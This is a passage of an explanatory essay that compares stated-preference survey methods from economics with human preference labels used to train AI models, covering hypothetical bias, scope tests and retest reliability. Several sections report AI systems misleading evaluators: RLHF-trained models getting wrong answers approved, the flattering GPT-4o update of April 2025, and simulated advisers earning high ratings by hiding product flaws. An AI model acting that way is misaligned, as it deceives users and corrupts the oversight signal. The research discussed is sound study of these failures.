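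### When people think their answers count

If people answer carelessly or generously because their answers have no consequences, the gap between their answers and their behaviour should shrink when they believe their answers do have consequences. Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau (2012), in *Truth in Consequentiality*, tested this with 220 volunteers in Quebec. Each person voted yes or no on 12 projects to plant rows of trees on farmland. The projects differed in length, width and location, and cost each participant between C$10 and C$75.

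The researchers assigned people at random to four versions:

- In the first, a die picked one of the 12 projects. The chance that it went ahead equaled its share of yes votes, and if it did, everyone in the session paid.
- In the second, every vote put a poker chip in a bag, and a single draw decided which project, if any, went ahead. The odds were the same as with the die, but it was harder to see that each vote stood alone.
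- In the third, people knew that their votes could lead to a real project and a real payment, but not how.
- In the fourth, nobody paid. The researchers said only that a government agency would receive the results, which they also told the other groups.

The three paying groups showed no statistically significant differences in how they valued the trees. For a roadside planting 600 meters long and three rows wide, the estimated average value was C$45.05 in the first group and C$59.63, or 32 percent higher, in the group that did not pay. People who did not pay also put a higher value on extra length and extra rows, so in this case the bias would not cancel out in a comparison between two projects.

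After the votes, Vossler and colleagues asked participants how strongly they believed public authorities would take their choices into account. Of the 55 people who did not pay, 25 answered "weakly" or less. When the researchers left those 25 out, they could no longer detect a difference between the remaining non-payers' votes and those of any paying group.

This result is encouraging, but it comes from 30 people, and a sample that small can easily miss a real difference. The researchers also didn't assign people their beliefs about influence. People who trust the authorities to listen may differ in other ways from people who don't, and some may have adjusted their answer about influence to fit the votes they had just cast. Vossler and colleagues checked statistically for this kind of problem and found no sign of it. A cleaner experiment would randomly assign people to be told that their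 vote has, say, a 20 or an 80 percent chance of counting. Carson, Groves and two colleagues ran a field test of probabilistic influence in 2004, and Vossler and colleagues describe the results of that and similar studies as sharper than their own.

Repeated questions performed better in their experiment than the theory predicts. Only one of the 55 people who did not pay reported changing any vote because of how others might vote, compared with a quarter of the group that paid under an unknown rule. Vossler and colleagues suspect that people cannot work out how to gain from misreporting when the task is complicated and the decision process is obscure. Annotators may be unable to work this out either.

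### What could count as the real thing for a rating?

Annotation has no direct counterpart to paying. The closest might be to make the annotator bear the consequences of her choice, for example by having her do her own work the next day with the model she preferred. This would show whether she praises responses she would never use, but not whether a model she is happy to keep using misleads her.

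The economists' experiments have the same limitation. They measure hypothetical bias, the difference between what people say they would do and what they actually do. If a shopper says she would pay $40 for a juicer and then pays $40, her answer counts as accurate even if the juicer breaks within a week. A person can also sincerely prefer something that turns out worse for her, and a researcher needs a standard other than her own choice to detect that.

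Correctness is the easiest outcome to check people's judgements against. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to judge whether a model's answers to programming problems and questions about long passages were right, then compared their verdicts with known solutions. After RLHF, people judged the model's answers correct more often, but the model was no better at the tasks. Out of every 100 wrong answers, people approved about 24 more than before on the reading questions and about 18 more on the programming problems. The evaluators reported what they believed, but RLHF had made them more likely to believe wrong answers. The models are old by now, and people with more time would presumably have caught more errors, but annotators on a production schedule are also short of time.

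Task success is a broader standard than correctness, because a correct response may still not help. In *The RealHumanEval* (2024), Mozannar, Chen and colleagues had 243 programmers work on coding tasks with help from one of seven models. Models that scored better on standard tests generally made programmers more productive, but the programmers' preferences did not correlate with their performance. Seven is a small number of models for detecting a correlation, and a programmer may reasonably like a tool that saves effort without saving time. The result shows that preference and productivity differ, but not that the preferences were mistaken.

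A later experiment comes closer to showing a mistake, because it asked developers about speed itself. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 tasks that 16 developers did in their own projects. Afterward, the developers estimated that AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but they had taken 19 percent longer with it. The slowdown was measured with early-2025 tools and is weak evidence about current ones. The misjudgment is more relevant here, because these experts were assessing their own finished work and had far more information than an annotator who reads two responses.

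OpenAI's experience in April 2025 is a warning against relying on continued use, which companies can measure cheaply and which looks like the natural equivalent of a purchase. On April 25, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that this and other changes together had probably weakened the main reward signal that kept flattery in check.

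Before the release, OpenAI had let a small number of users try the update, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but the company went ahead. The clicks and the trial results were both favourable, and neither revealed the problem. Users probably did like the flattering answers, so the episode is closer to the case of the mistaken evaluators than to hypothetical bias. Still, this is the company's explanation of its own error. It changed several things at once and published no experiment isolating the effect of the clicks.

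*Putting the H Back in RLHF*, a workshop talk by Kirk, describes ongoing research in which what people say they want from AI systems often conflicts with how they use them, especially over a system's social abilities and when people use it over a long period. Suppose someone says he does not want a chatbot to act like a friend, then spends every evening with one that does. An economist would normally trust the behavior. But he may have accurately described the life he wants and failed to live it, in which case a developer who trains on his evening conversations will make it harder for him to live that way.

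One remedy is to ask people for ratings after they know what happened. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied models that advise people on purchases, restaurants and online courses. In ordinary RLHF, the customer rates the advice immediately, when her only forecast of the outcome may come from the adviser. If the adviser hides the fact that a television lacks a feature she needs, she is satisfied and rates the advice well. In *RLHS*, evaluators instead saw a simulated outcome before giving their rating. Models trained on these later ratings served users better than models trained on immediate ones. The immediate ratings were sincere, but the evaluators lacked information that the model could earn higher ratings by withholding.

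Simulation lets evaluators see the likely consequences of an AI's advice before they rate it, so developers don't have to wait for the real outcomes. It works best when the relevant consequences are few and easy to foresee, such as a buyer finding that a television lacks a feature. It is less suited to advice about a career or a family quarrel, which may take years to prove good or bad, because a simulator can show evaluators only the consequences it predicts.

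## Tests of whether answers respond to magnitude

When researchers have no outcome to check answers against, they can check whether the answers are consistent with each other. If people would pay $20 to save 2,000 birds, they should pay at least that much to save 200,000. Economists call this a scope test because it checks whether stated value rises with the amount of the good. The NOAA panel considered a survey unreliable if its answers responded too little to the scale of the damage. AI developers need a similar check, because a model trained on human judgments should learn that a dangerous error matters more than a clumsy sentence.

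In an internal scope test, the same person values several amounts of a good. In an external test, the sample is split into groups that each value a different amount. Carson reports that surveys almost always pass internal tests. Critics reply that anyone who sees two amounts will name a higher figure for the larger one, just to be consistent.

Carson's counterexample is a survey that asked respondents to value three successive rises in the water level of Mono Lake in California. They valued the second rise more than the first, but the third much less than either, although the extra water would cost more each time. The third rise would have toppled many of the rock towers that made the lake famous. These respondents were clearly reading the descriptions. But they could compare the three rises, whereas an agency often asks about a single program. The external test is closer to that situation.

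### A hundred times as many birds

The best-known external test is in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992). Exxon funded it after the Valdez spill, though one member of the team later wrote that the company did not influence the choice of topics or the conduct of the studies.

The researchers gave questionnaires to 1,205 people in two suburban Atlanta shopping malls. The questionnaires proposed a rule requiring covers on ponds of waste oil in the southwestern United States, where migrating waterfowl land and die. They asked for the most that respondents would pay for this protection. The three versions differed only in how many deaths the covers would prevent each year. The researchers excluded 350 people, mostly because they gave no figure or answered zero as a protest. The rest answered as follows:

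| Birds saved each year | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 288 | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | 286 | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | 281 | $88 | $25 |

Scope elasticity puts this response into a single number. It is roughly the percentage by which stated value rises when the amount of the good rises by 1 percent. For a change as large as this one, it is easiest to calculate with logarithms:

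$$\frac{\ln(88/80)}{\ln(200{,}000/2{,}000)} = \frac{0.095}{4.605} \approx 0.02$$

An elasticity of 1 would mean that value rises in proportion to the number of birds, and an elasticity of 0 would mean that it does not rise at all. At an elasticity of 0.02, saving twice as many birds is worth 1.4 percent more. Answers varied widely within each group, so the true difference between the largest and smallest programs could plausibly be anywhere from −$21 to $37. Even a difference of $37 implies an elasticity of only about 0.1.

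An elasticity below 1 can be reasonable, because people may care less about each additional bird. If value rose with the square root of the number saved, the elasticity would be 0.5, and the largest program would be worth ten times as much as the smallest. In this survey it was worth 1.1 times as much. The value per bird therefore depends almost entirely on the number of birds the survey mentions. It is 4 cents for the smallest program and less than a twentieth of a cent for the largest. If an agency split the largest program into a hundred programs of 2,000 birds and surveyed a separate group about each, the average values would add up to $8,000 per household instead of $88.

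Desvousges and colleagues concluded that such surveys were not accurate enough for damage claims. In a second experiment, people said they would pay no more for a program covering all oil spills than for one covering only small spills. But Carson points out that the questionnaire gave the larger program a lower chance of success, so respondents had a reason not to pay more for it.

Carson also found a weakness in the bird questionnaire. It described the three numbers as "much less than 1%," "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population, so all three programs would seem small to someone who thinks in percentages. When he used a version of the data with the most extreme answers trimmed, value rose with the percentage saved, though not at every step. He has a low opinion of quick shopping-mall surveys like this one, but he concedes that it probably counts as evidence of insensitivity.

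### Scope and embedding

The dispute began in 1984, when Daniel Kahneman reported that Toronto residents in a survey would pay only slightly more to protect fish in all of Ontario's lakes than in the lakes of one small district. Carson later read the amounts off Kahneman's graph and found a difference of about 50 percent. Kahneman had published no statistical test of the difference.

In 1992, Kahneman and Jack Knetsch published a related experiment that people often confuse with a scope test. One group valued better rescue equipment and personnel on their own, at an average of $123. A second group first valued disaster preparedness as a whole, then allotted an average of $75 of that amount to rescue equipment and personnel. A third group started with environmental services in general, worked down through disaster preparedness to rescue equipment and personnel, and allotted them an average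 of $14.

Kahneman and Knetsch called this embedding. Carson argues that economic theory predicts it, because people who have already committed money to other public services have less left to spend and may need the next service less.

A scope test uses only each group's first answer. The averages were $136 for environmental services, $152 for disaster preparedness, and $123 for rescue equipment and personnel. Environmental services, the broadest category, should have received the highest value. But people who heard "environmental services" had little reason to think it included disaster preparedness, and each group had fewer than 80 members.

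Respondents can also understand a larger program but doubt that anyone will deliver it. In a Kentucky survey, people valued saving all of the state's horse farms less than saving 75 percent of them, probably because they found complete success implausible. Respondents may also not believe that two programs differ. If one version of a survey describes protecting a habitat for two endangered species and another describes protecting the same habitat for five, people who read the first may reasonably assume that all five will benefit.

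### How much response is enough?

Carson found more than 30 studies with external tests in which value rose significantly with scope, 19 of them about goods with substantial passive-use value. He concluded that insensitivity results from poor surveys and is not inherent in the method. Some apparent failures came from the analysis. An Exxon-sponsored team found no significant difference in the values people stated for three wilderness areas of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3 million acres, but its test ignored the order of the sizes. Carson and a colleague reanalyzed the same data by relating value directly to acreage and found a significant rise.

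Burrows, Newman and colleagues (2017), in *Do contingent valuation estimates of willingness to pay for non-use environmental goods*, reached a much less favorable conclusion from 111 studies, of which 54 percent failed. The failure rate was 49 percent from 1987 to 2001 and 59 percent from 2001 to 2016, so researchers had apparently not solved the problem despite two decades of experience.

The two reviews count different things. Carson listed studies that had at least one significant scope effect, and he included goods that people use themselves, such as safer drinking water and shorter hospital waits. Burrows and colleagues considered only environmental goods that people value at least partly without using them, and they divided studies with mixed results between passes and failures. Whether a study passes also depends on its sample size, because a small sample can fail to reveal a real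 difference and a large one can make a tiny response statistically significant.

Elasticities are more informative than pass-or-fail test results, but Burrows and colleagues could analyze them for only 21 studies. The elasticity was below 0.1 in nine studies and below 0.2 in three more. Only three studies had elasticities above 0.5. Burrows and colleagues attribute these weak responses largely to warm glow. The elasticities alone can't establish this, because respondents who doubt that a large program will work would produce the same pattern.

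Economists also disagree about how much theory requires answers to change with magnitude. Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012), in *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, favor an adding-up test. One group values the first part of a program, another values the second part assuming the first is already in place, and a third values the whole. The first two values should add up to the third. Because the second group assumes the first part is in place, the test allows for people valuing each addition less than the one before. Carson notes that earlier adding-up tests relied on strong assumptions about how people value money and public goods.

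Desvousges, Mathews and Train could assess the size of the response in only three studies, and they judged it inadequate in all three. One of these studies had passed the ordinary scope test. Chapman, Bishop and colleagues, who conducted that study, objected in *On the adequacy of scope test results* (2016) that the critics had misread the scenarios respondents saw and that the criteria could not be applied to their study. If they are right, only two studies remain, which is too few to support a general conclusion about the method.

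Whitehead (2016), in *Plausible Responsiveness To Scope In Contingent Valuation*, proposed using elasticity instead of the adding-up test. He simulated the elasticities implied by two common assumptions about how value depends on quantity, and the estimates he collected from real surveys fell within the simulated range. Those answers could therefore have come from people with ordinary preferences, but careless answers can fall in the same range.

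In a Norwegian survey, the measured response to scope depended on the analysis. Faria Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, asked respondents to value preventing Arctic oil spills of four sizes. At first, the only significant difference was between the values for preventing the smallest spill (1,086 kroner) and a very large one (1,869 kroner). The response to scope improved when the researchers allowed for people's doubts about whether the program would work, excluded some respondents based on follow-up questions, and assumed that each increase in scope matters less than the last. They concluded that failing a scope test is not enough to make a study invalid.

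These adjustments are reasonable, but a researcher who can choose among them after seeing the data has several chances to turn a failure into a pass. The test would be more convincing if the researcher chose the exclusions and the smallest acceptable response before collecting any answers.

### What a binary label leaves out

When an annotator chooses the better of two responses, the label records which one they preferred but not by how much. Suppose one response wins its comparison by correcting a spelling mistake in a letter, and another wins a separate comparison by correcting a medicine dose that could kill someone. Each enters the preference dataset as one win, so in this sense a binary label has a scope elasticity of zero by design.

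Developers hope to use the Bradley–Terry model to recover the size of a preference from how often people share it. But if 99 percent of annotators choose the corrected response in each of two comparisons, the formula gives both corrections the same score difference, 4.6, even if one matters much more. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) make this objection in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* and add that most datasets contain only one judgment of each pair, so there is no percentage to observe. The lack of repeated judgments is less serious, because a reward model can learn from many similar pairs how often people reject spelling mistakes. However, the percentage still shows only how reliably people see that one response is better, and everyone may see that even when the improvement is trivial.

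Whitfill and Slocum call binary labels ordinal because the labels only rank responses, and they call amounts cardinal because amounts also show how far apart the responses are. They prove that no training method using only ordinal labels can always find the model a developer would prefer.

A made-up example with two models and two prompts shows how the proof works. The models behave identically except that Model 1 gives the correct dose and writes a clumsy letter, while Model 2 gives a dangerous dose and writes a polished letter. A clinic and a letter-writing company each want to choose between them. The numbers show how much each improvement matters to each buyer:

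| | Correct dose instead of dangerous dose | Polished letter instead of clumsy letter | Preferred model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 100 | 0.2 | Model 1 |
| Letter-writing company | 0.1 | 5 | Model 2 |

Both buyers prefer the correct dose to the dangerous one and the polished letter to the clumsy one, so their annotators produce identical labels. A training method given identical labels must make the same choice for both buyers, which leaves one of them with the wrong model. Collecting more labels of this kind would not help, because they would also be identical.

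The proof is sound, but its result is narrower than the word "impossibility" suggests. It shows that ordinal labels can't guarantee the right choice, but it doesn't show how often they lead to the wrong one. A developer can also supply the missing information directly, for instance by giving medical prompts more weight.

The missing information also doesn't have to be cardinal. The clinic could ask its annotators, "Which of these two corrections matters more?" Ranking the two corrections is enough to choose between the two models. Whitfill and Slocum's proof covers only comparisons between responses to the same prompt. With many prompts, a developer would need many such questions, including some about whether one large improvement outweighs several small ones.

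To show that training makes trade-offs between prompts, the study tracked 100 comparisons kept out of the training data. It used direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that doesn't need a separate reward model. The average penalty fell, but for 27 of the 100 comparisons it ended higher than it began. Some of these may have been mislabeled or hard to learn, so the increases don't necessarily mean that training sacrificed one prompt for another.

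### Asking annotators what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum's solution comes from valuation surveys: they ask annotators the most they would pay to receive the better response instead of the worse one. Training then makes the difference between the two scores match the stated amount. If $w$ is the amount an annotator would pay to move from response $y$ to response $y'$, the penalty is

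$$\left(r(x,y') - r(x,y) - w\right)^2$$

For example, if the annotator would pay $5 and the scores differ by 3, the penalty is 4. With complete data and accurate amounts, this method finds the developer's preferred model. The proof also assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to a person however much they have already spent.

Five annotators, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, valued over 25,000 pairs of responses from two public datasets. They reported that naming an amount took about 6 to 10 percent longer than just choosing between the responses. Whitfill and Slocum divided each person's amounts by their standard deviation so that someone who habitually names large sums would not dominate. In some trials, the annotators valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1 instead of in dollars. This resembles the NOAA panel's idea of comparing new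 oil spills with a few standard ones.

The annotators earned about $15 an hour, plus bonuses for agreeing with each other, which could push unusual judgments toward the middle. They agreed about 67 percent of the time on a small set of shared items. Only one annotator judged each item in the training data, so that data can't show where annotators would have disagreed.

In the first experiment, annotators compared two simplified models that differed on only three prompts. They gave choices and amounts for the individual responses and said which model they preferred overall. The method that used amounts picked a preferred model in 90.3 percent of 401 cases, and DPO did so in 83.3 percent. Almost all of this difference comes from 36 cases in which the methods disagreed and the annotator had a clear favorite. The method that used amounts picked that favorite in 32 of them.

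This is the most direct evidence that the amounts contain useful information, but it resembles an internal scope test. An annotator who has just priced one improvement at $5 and two others at $1 each may feel obliged to prefer the model with the $5 improvement. Whitfill and Slocum also tried several versions of the experiment in a pilot and expanded one that looked promising. If the 401 cases include the pilot data, this selection could exaggerate the result.

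A second experiment replaced the human annotators with an existing reward model, which supplied exact score differences. Training on these differences produced an average reward 50 percent higher than training on the binary choices alone. This shows that data on the size of a preference would be valuable if annotators could report it without error.

In the third experiment, they trained a small language model on the human data. The version trained on amounts won 5.9 percent of its comparisons with GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, an automated test of chatbot responses, while the DPO version won 3.8 percent. That is 55 percent more wins, but only about two more per hundred comparisons. They report no margin of error.

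The results on new human comparisons are harder to interpret. The two versions identified the preferred response 51.6 and 51.1 percent of the time, barely above chance. When Whitfill and Slocum weighted each comparison by the stated amount, the figures were 56.7 and 52.8 percent. The version trained on amounts did somewhat better on differences of substance, and DPO did better on differences of style, which fits their theory. But both versions fell to 34 percent, well below chance, when they changed a setting that controls how far training may move the model. Because the results are this unstable, a gap of a few percentage points is weak evidence.

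They also report that the model trained on amounts predicted new amounts with 56 percent less squared error than DPO. This is unsurprising, because they trained that model to minimize squared error on amounts and trained DPO without them. The first model could have done better just by learning the amounts' typical size. A fairer test would randomly shuffle the amounts among the training comparisons, keep the winners the same, and check whether the advantage disappears.

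### Do the amounts mean what they need to mean?

Nobody in these experiments paid for a response. Whitfill and Slocum defend this by citing Murphy and colleagues as evidence that real and hypothetical payments are often similar, but hypothetical payments in that analysis exceeded real ones by a median of 35 percent.

If people overstated every amount by the same factor, dividing by the standard deviation would remove the error. But Murphy and colleagues found that overstatement grew with the amount. Under their simplest model, an improvement priced at $32.50 would really be worth only about 1.6 times as much as one priced at $10, rather than 3.25 times as much. Even a weaker version of this pattern would matter, because the method depends on ratios.

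Insensitivity to scope would distort the ratios in the opposite direction. If annotators' amounts had an elasticity of 0.2 with respect to the harm an error could do, an error a hundred times as harmful would receive an amount only 2.5 times as large. The amounts would still be more informative than a binary label, unless noise hid the difference.

Whitfill and Slocum report no scope test. The closest they come is two examples from the dataset. An annotator gave a high value of 6.34 to a proper answer about data structures when the alternative was a spreadsheet error message, and a low value of 0.13 to the better of two adequate answers about the nuclear family. These values are sensible, but two examples can't show whether the values in between are in proportion.

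An annotator may also be the wrong person to ask for a price. She might pay nothing for correct advice about a medicine she doesn't take, while the person who wrote the prompt would pay a lot. Whitfill and Slocum want to measure the developer's preferences, so the instructions should specify whose benefit annotators are valuing.

### Grades and margins

The graded labels that many interfaces already collect are a cheaper way to record strength.

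A margin loss puts the grades to use. The developer assigns each grade a margin $m$ and subtracts it from the difference between the two scores:

$$-\ln\left(\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y) - r(x,y') - m)}}\right)$$

Here $y$ is the response the annotator chose. Suppose it scores 1.39 more than the other, and the margins are 0 for "slightly better," 1 for "better" and 2 for "much better." The penalties are then 0.22, 0.52 and 1.04, respectively. Training therefore pushes harder to separate the two responses when the annotator called the chosen one much better.

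In the example of the clinic and the letter-writing company, the clinic's annotators might now call the correct dose "much better" and the polished letter "slightly better," while the company's annotators do the reverse. Because the labels would differ, training could result in a different model for each buyer.

The developer still has to make up the margins, because the grades don't show whether "much better" is three times as strong a preference as "slightly better" or thirty times. Whitfill and Slocum similarly object that on a rating scale, a score of 5 out of 5 does not mean five times as good as a score of 1. They add that two existing methods for using strength of preference, ODPO and REBEL, take it from a reward model trained on ordinal labels, so they add no new information from people.

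Annotators may also grade each pair by the standards of its own prompt. They may rate one poem "much better" than another by the standards of poetry, but rate a medical answer only "slightly better" even though it could prevent an injury. Instructions could fix this by defining the grades in terms of consequences and giving every annotator the same few reference examples. Otherwise, a developer who trains with margins based on the grades may teach the model to give more weight to the difference between the poems than to the difference between the medical answers.

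### A scope test for ratings

A developer can find out whether grades or amounts respond to magnitude by planting errors in correct responses. The test could work like this:

1. An expert checks a set of correct responses and makes three faulty copies of each, with one, three and nine factual errors. The copy with three errors includes the error from the first copy, and the copy with nine includes all three. Length and formatting stay the same.
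2. Each annotator compares the correct response with one faulty copy, chosen at random. The developer hides these comparisons among ordinary work, as with golden questions.
3. The annotator chooses the better response and gives a grade or an amount.
4. Afterward, the annotator marks any errors she noticed.

The fourth step is necessary because an average can rise even if no individual cares about the number of errors. Suppose annotators notice each error 30 percent of the time, always choose the correct response if they notice any, and guess if they notice none. The chance of noticing at least one error is 30 percent with one error, 66 percent with three and 96 percent with nine, so the correct response would win 65, 83 and 98 percent of the time. The win rate rises only because nine errors are harder to miss than one, but it could be mistaken for an excellent response to scope.

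The developer should also examine how the grades or amounts change with the number of errors each annotator noticed. If annotators who noticed one error and annotators who noticed six give the same grade, the grades don't measure how bad a response is. If few annotators notice any errors, the developer needs to give them more time or find more knowledgeable ones, and a finer scale won't help.

When the answers are dollar amounts, the developer can calculate an elasticity. If the average answer is $2 for one error and $3 for nine, the elasticity is $\ln 1.5 / \ln 9$, or about 0.18. The elasticity need not be 1, because a response with three serious errors may already be useless, and six more can't make it much worse. The developer should decide beforehand on the smallest acceptable change in the answers and use a statistical test that accounts for the order of the three versions. About 90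 independent judgments per version would usually be enough to detect a difference between win rates of 65 and 83 percent.

To test whether grades reflect the severity of errors as well as their number, the developer could make three more copies with a single error each: a misspelled word, a wrong date and a dose ten times too high. Annotators who notice the wrong dose should grade their copy much more harshly than those who notice the misspelling. If both groups choose "much better" equally often, the grades contain no more information about severity than a binary label, and a margin loss would add only noise.

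## Repeated measurement: do people give the same answer twice?

A retest asks the same person the same question on a second occasion, whereas a scope test compares answers to different questions. Retest agreement is the share of items on which the person gives the same answer both times. It measures reliability, but two things can distort it.

People who remember their first answer may repeat it to be consistent, which raises agreement without making their judgment any steadier. Real changes in people's preferences lower agreement, even if both answers were accurate. For example, *Stability of stated preferences* (Luyten, 2023) studied people's priorities for vaccines before and during the first wave of COVID-19, when someone could have good reasons to answer differently.

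Rakotonarivo, Schaafsma and Hockley (2016), in *A systematic review of the reliability and validity of discrete choice experiments*, concede that unstable preferences are hard to tell apart from an unreliable survey. They point out that people's circumstances are less likely to change if the interval between surveys is short. But people also remember more of their earlier answers then.

### Answers from people with no opinion

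In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse analyzed surveys in which interviewers asked the same Americans the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical issue, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, and 10 in 20 would have done so if everyone had answered by tossing a coin.

One question, put to the same people in 1956, 1958 and 1960, asked whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. The 1956 answers predicted the 1960 answers about as well as they predicted the 1958 ones. If people had been changing their minds gradually, more of them should have changed their answers in four years than in two. Converse concluded that a minority held firm opinions on this issue and that everyone else answered more or less at random. Researchers came to call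 answers from people who hold no opinion on the question "non-attitudes".

His explanation implies that if a share $s$ of people have firm opinions and the rest toss a coin, the share who give the same answer twice is $s + (1-s)/2$. If 13 people in 20 give the same answer twice, $s$ is 30 percent, and the other 70 percent would have no opinion.

Christopher Achen blamed the questions instead. In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975), he argued that someone with a settled view can still respond differently each time to a vaguely worded statement. When he corrected statistically for this error, the underlying attitudes looked quite stable. The amount of error was also only weakly related to people's education or interest in politics. If non-attitudes were the cause, people who follow politics should have shown much less of it.

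A third possibility is that people form a preference as they answer, based on whatever the question brings to mind. They would then lean toward one side without always choosing it. If everyone chose their favored side 77 percent of the time, their two answers would again match 65 percent of the time.

The explanations call for different remedies. If annotators have no preference between many pairs of responses, the developer should let them say so. If the instructions are vague, the developer should rewrite them.

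### Retests in valuation surveys

The NOAA panel worried that answers might change over time, and recommended averaging over independent samples drawn at different times. Carson, Hanemann and colleagues (1997), in *Temporal Reliability of Estimates From Contingent Valuation*, tested this for the program to protect Prince William Sound and found that the survey's timing had no significant effect on the results. In 1998, McConnell and colleagues reviewed contingent valuation retests and concluded that stated values were stable over two years.

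Those findings concern average values. *Test-retest reliability of willingness to pay* (2006) describes a health survey that interviewed the same people three times within five weeks. Reliability was acceptable but not substantial, and average willingness to pay shifted significantly between the first and second interviews. Few people's circumstances can have changed much in five weeks, though some may have thought harder about the question after hearing it once.

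The most detailed evidence on individuals comes from Switzerland. Brouwer, Logar and Sheremet (2016), in *Choice Consistency and Preference Stability in Test-Retests of Discrete Choice Experiment*, surveyed 1,000 people in May 2012 about removing traces of medicines, pesticides and other chemicals from wastewater. In each of six tasks, people chose between two plans and no change. The plans added between 10 and 150 francs to the household's annual water bill. The researchers sent everyone the same tasks in the same order after 6 months and again after 24 months. Of the original 1,000, 304 completed the second survey, 245 the third, and 131 all three.

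Among those 131 people, 63 percent of choices were the same after six months and 59 percent after two years. If people had chosen at random in the same overall proportions, about 40 percent of choices would have matched. One person in five repeated all six choices after six months, and one in nine did so after two years.

Much of this inconsistency was probably already present in the first survey. The researchers repeated the opening task later in that questionnaire for 250 people without telling them, and only 80 percent chose the same option. Their incomes and views of water policy probably did not change in those few minutes, and remembering their first answer should have made them more likely to repeat it. Some people may still have been working out what they wanted, which would be a kind of real change.

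Two other environmental studies repeated the same tasks with the same people after about a year, one by Liebe and colleagues in 2012 and the other by Schaafsma, Brouwer and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal stability of preferences and willingness to pay for natural areas*. Their results fall in the same range:

| Study | Interval | Identical choices |
|---|---|---|
| Brouwer and colleagues | a few minutes | 80% |
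| Brouwer and colleagues | 6 months | 63% |
| Liebe and colleagues | about 1 year | 59% |
| Schaafsma and colleagues | 1 year | 57% |
| Brouwer and colleagues | 24 months | 59% |

Agreement hardly falls between six months and two years. As in Converse's data, this is difficult to explain by a gradual change of mind.

The Swiss results were more stable for the group than for individuals. Each option's share of the choices was similar at all three dates, and the researchers detected no change in the weights people gave to the attributes after 18 or 24 months. The money values changed more. Among the 131 people who answered every time, the estimated average value of reducing the risk nationwide went from 103 francs to 77 and then 87. Among all 304 people who answered the second survey, it rose from 106 to 141 francs during the same six months that it fell for the smaller group. Swiss opinion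 is unlikely to have both risen and fallen over that period, so the estimates themselves are probably unstable. Brouwer and colleagues doubt that an agency should reuse values from a choice experiment years later.

Other reviews also report mixed results. *Stability of willingness-to-pay for coastal management* notes that studies with two survey dates generally find significant differences in the structure of people's preferences. Rakotonarivo and colleagues found significant differences in 45 percent of 87 reliability results from choice experiments. But they counted tests that slightly altered the survey as well as tests that just repeated it, so the 45 percent is not a failure rate for retests alone.

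People in the Swiss survey were more likely to repeat a choice if they had said they were certain of it. A larger difference between the plans also made repetition more likely after six months, but not after two years. Annotators should likewise repeat a "much better" more often than a "slightly better" if their grades mean anything.

### Seventy-five comparisons, three days apart

Retests of human judgments about model responses are rare and small. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026), a study of assistants that remember facts about their users, includes a recent one. Participants compared two answers to a question they had once asked ChatGPT. The model wrote one answer after receiving some of their personal details and the other without any. Participants rated the pair on a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle.

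Ten participants came back three days later and judged some of the same pairs again, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68.0 percent. Agreement was 73.9 percent (34 of 46) where they had first answered "much better" and 58.6 percent (17 of 29) where they had answered "slightly better."

In some ways this was an easy test. People judged answers to their own questions, whereas hired annotators usually judge answers to other people's, and the researchers had picked pairs of answers that differed substantially. But the scoring was strict, because the study counted a move from "slightly better" to "about the same" as a failure to repeat the preference.

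The sample is too small to give a precise figure. If the 75 comparisons were independent, the standard error would be $\sqrt{0.68 \times 0.32 / 75}$, or 5.4 percentage points, and the 95 percent interval would be about 57 to 79 percent. But the comparisons came from only ten people, and some people are probably more consistent than others. If the correlation between one person's results is 0.1, then with an average of 7.5 comparisons per person, the variance grows by a factor of $1 + 6.5 \times 0.1 = 1.65$, and the interval widens to between 54 and 82 percent.

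The 15-point gap between strong and weak preferences is even less certain, with an interval from about −7 to 37 before allowing for clustering. The direction is plausible and matches the Swiss results on certainty, but the data are also consistent with no gap. The researchers nevertheless gave the gap as their reason for testing their reward model only on "much better" judgments, which left 291 pairs. Their reported accuracy is therefore for comparisons on which people felt strongly.

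Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran another small check in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*. Their annotators rated how similar two responses were overall, in meaning and in form. They repeated 24 ratings of each kind with the two responses in reverse order, and gave exactly the same rating 16 times for overall similarity, 18 for meaning and 19 for form. Because these were judgments of similarity on a five-point scale, they are only weak evidence about preferences. PRISM, a large collection of people's ratings of chatbot responses, also contains some repeated ratings.

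### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose an annotator picks the response she favors with probability $p$ each time, and her second answer does not depend on her first. She agrees with herself if she picks it twice or fails to pick it twice, so

$$\text{agreement} = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\sqrt{2 \times \text{agreement} - 1}}{2}$$

Agreement of 68 percent implies that $p$ is 0.80. The interval from 57 to 79 percent corresponds to values of $p$ between 0.69 and 0.88.

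The Bradley–Terry model allows for such inconsistency, so an annotator who contradicts herself on a third of these pairs may be behaving as the model assumes. Her inconsistency is a problem only if the developer treats each label as definitive.

The conversion also gives the upper limit on a reward model's accuracy at predicting single labels. A model that always predicted the response she favors would match her label 80 percent of the time, because she picks the other response the remaining 20 percent. This limit is higher than her agreement with herself because a retest compares two noisy answers, while a prediction is compared with only one.

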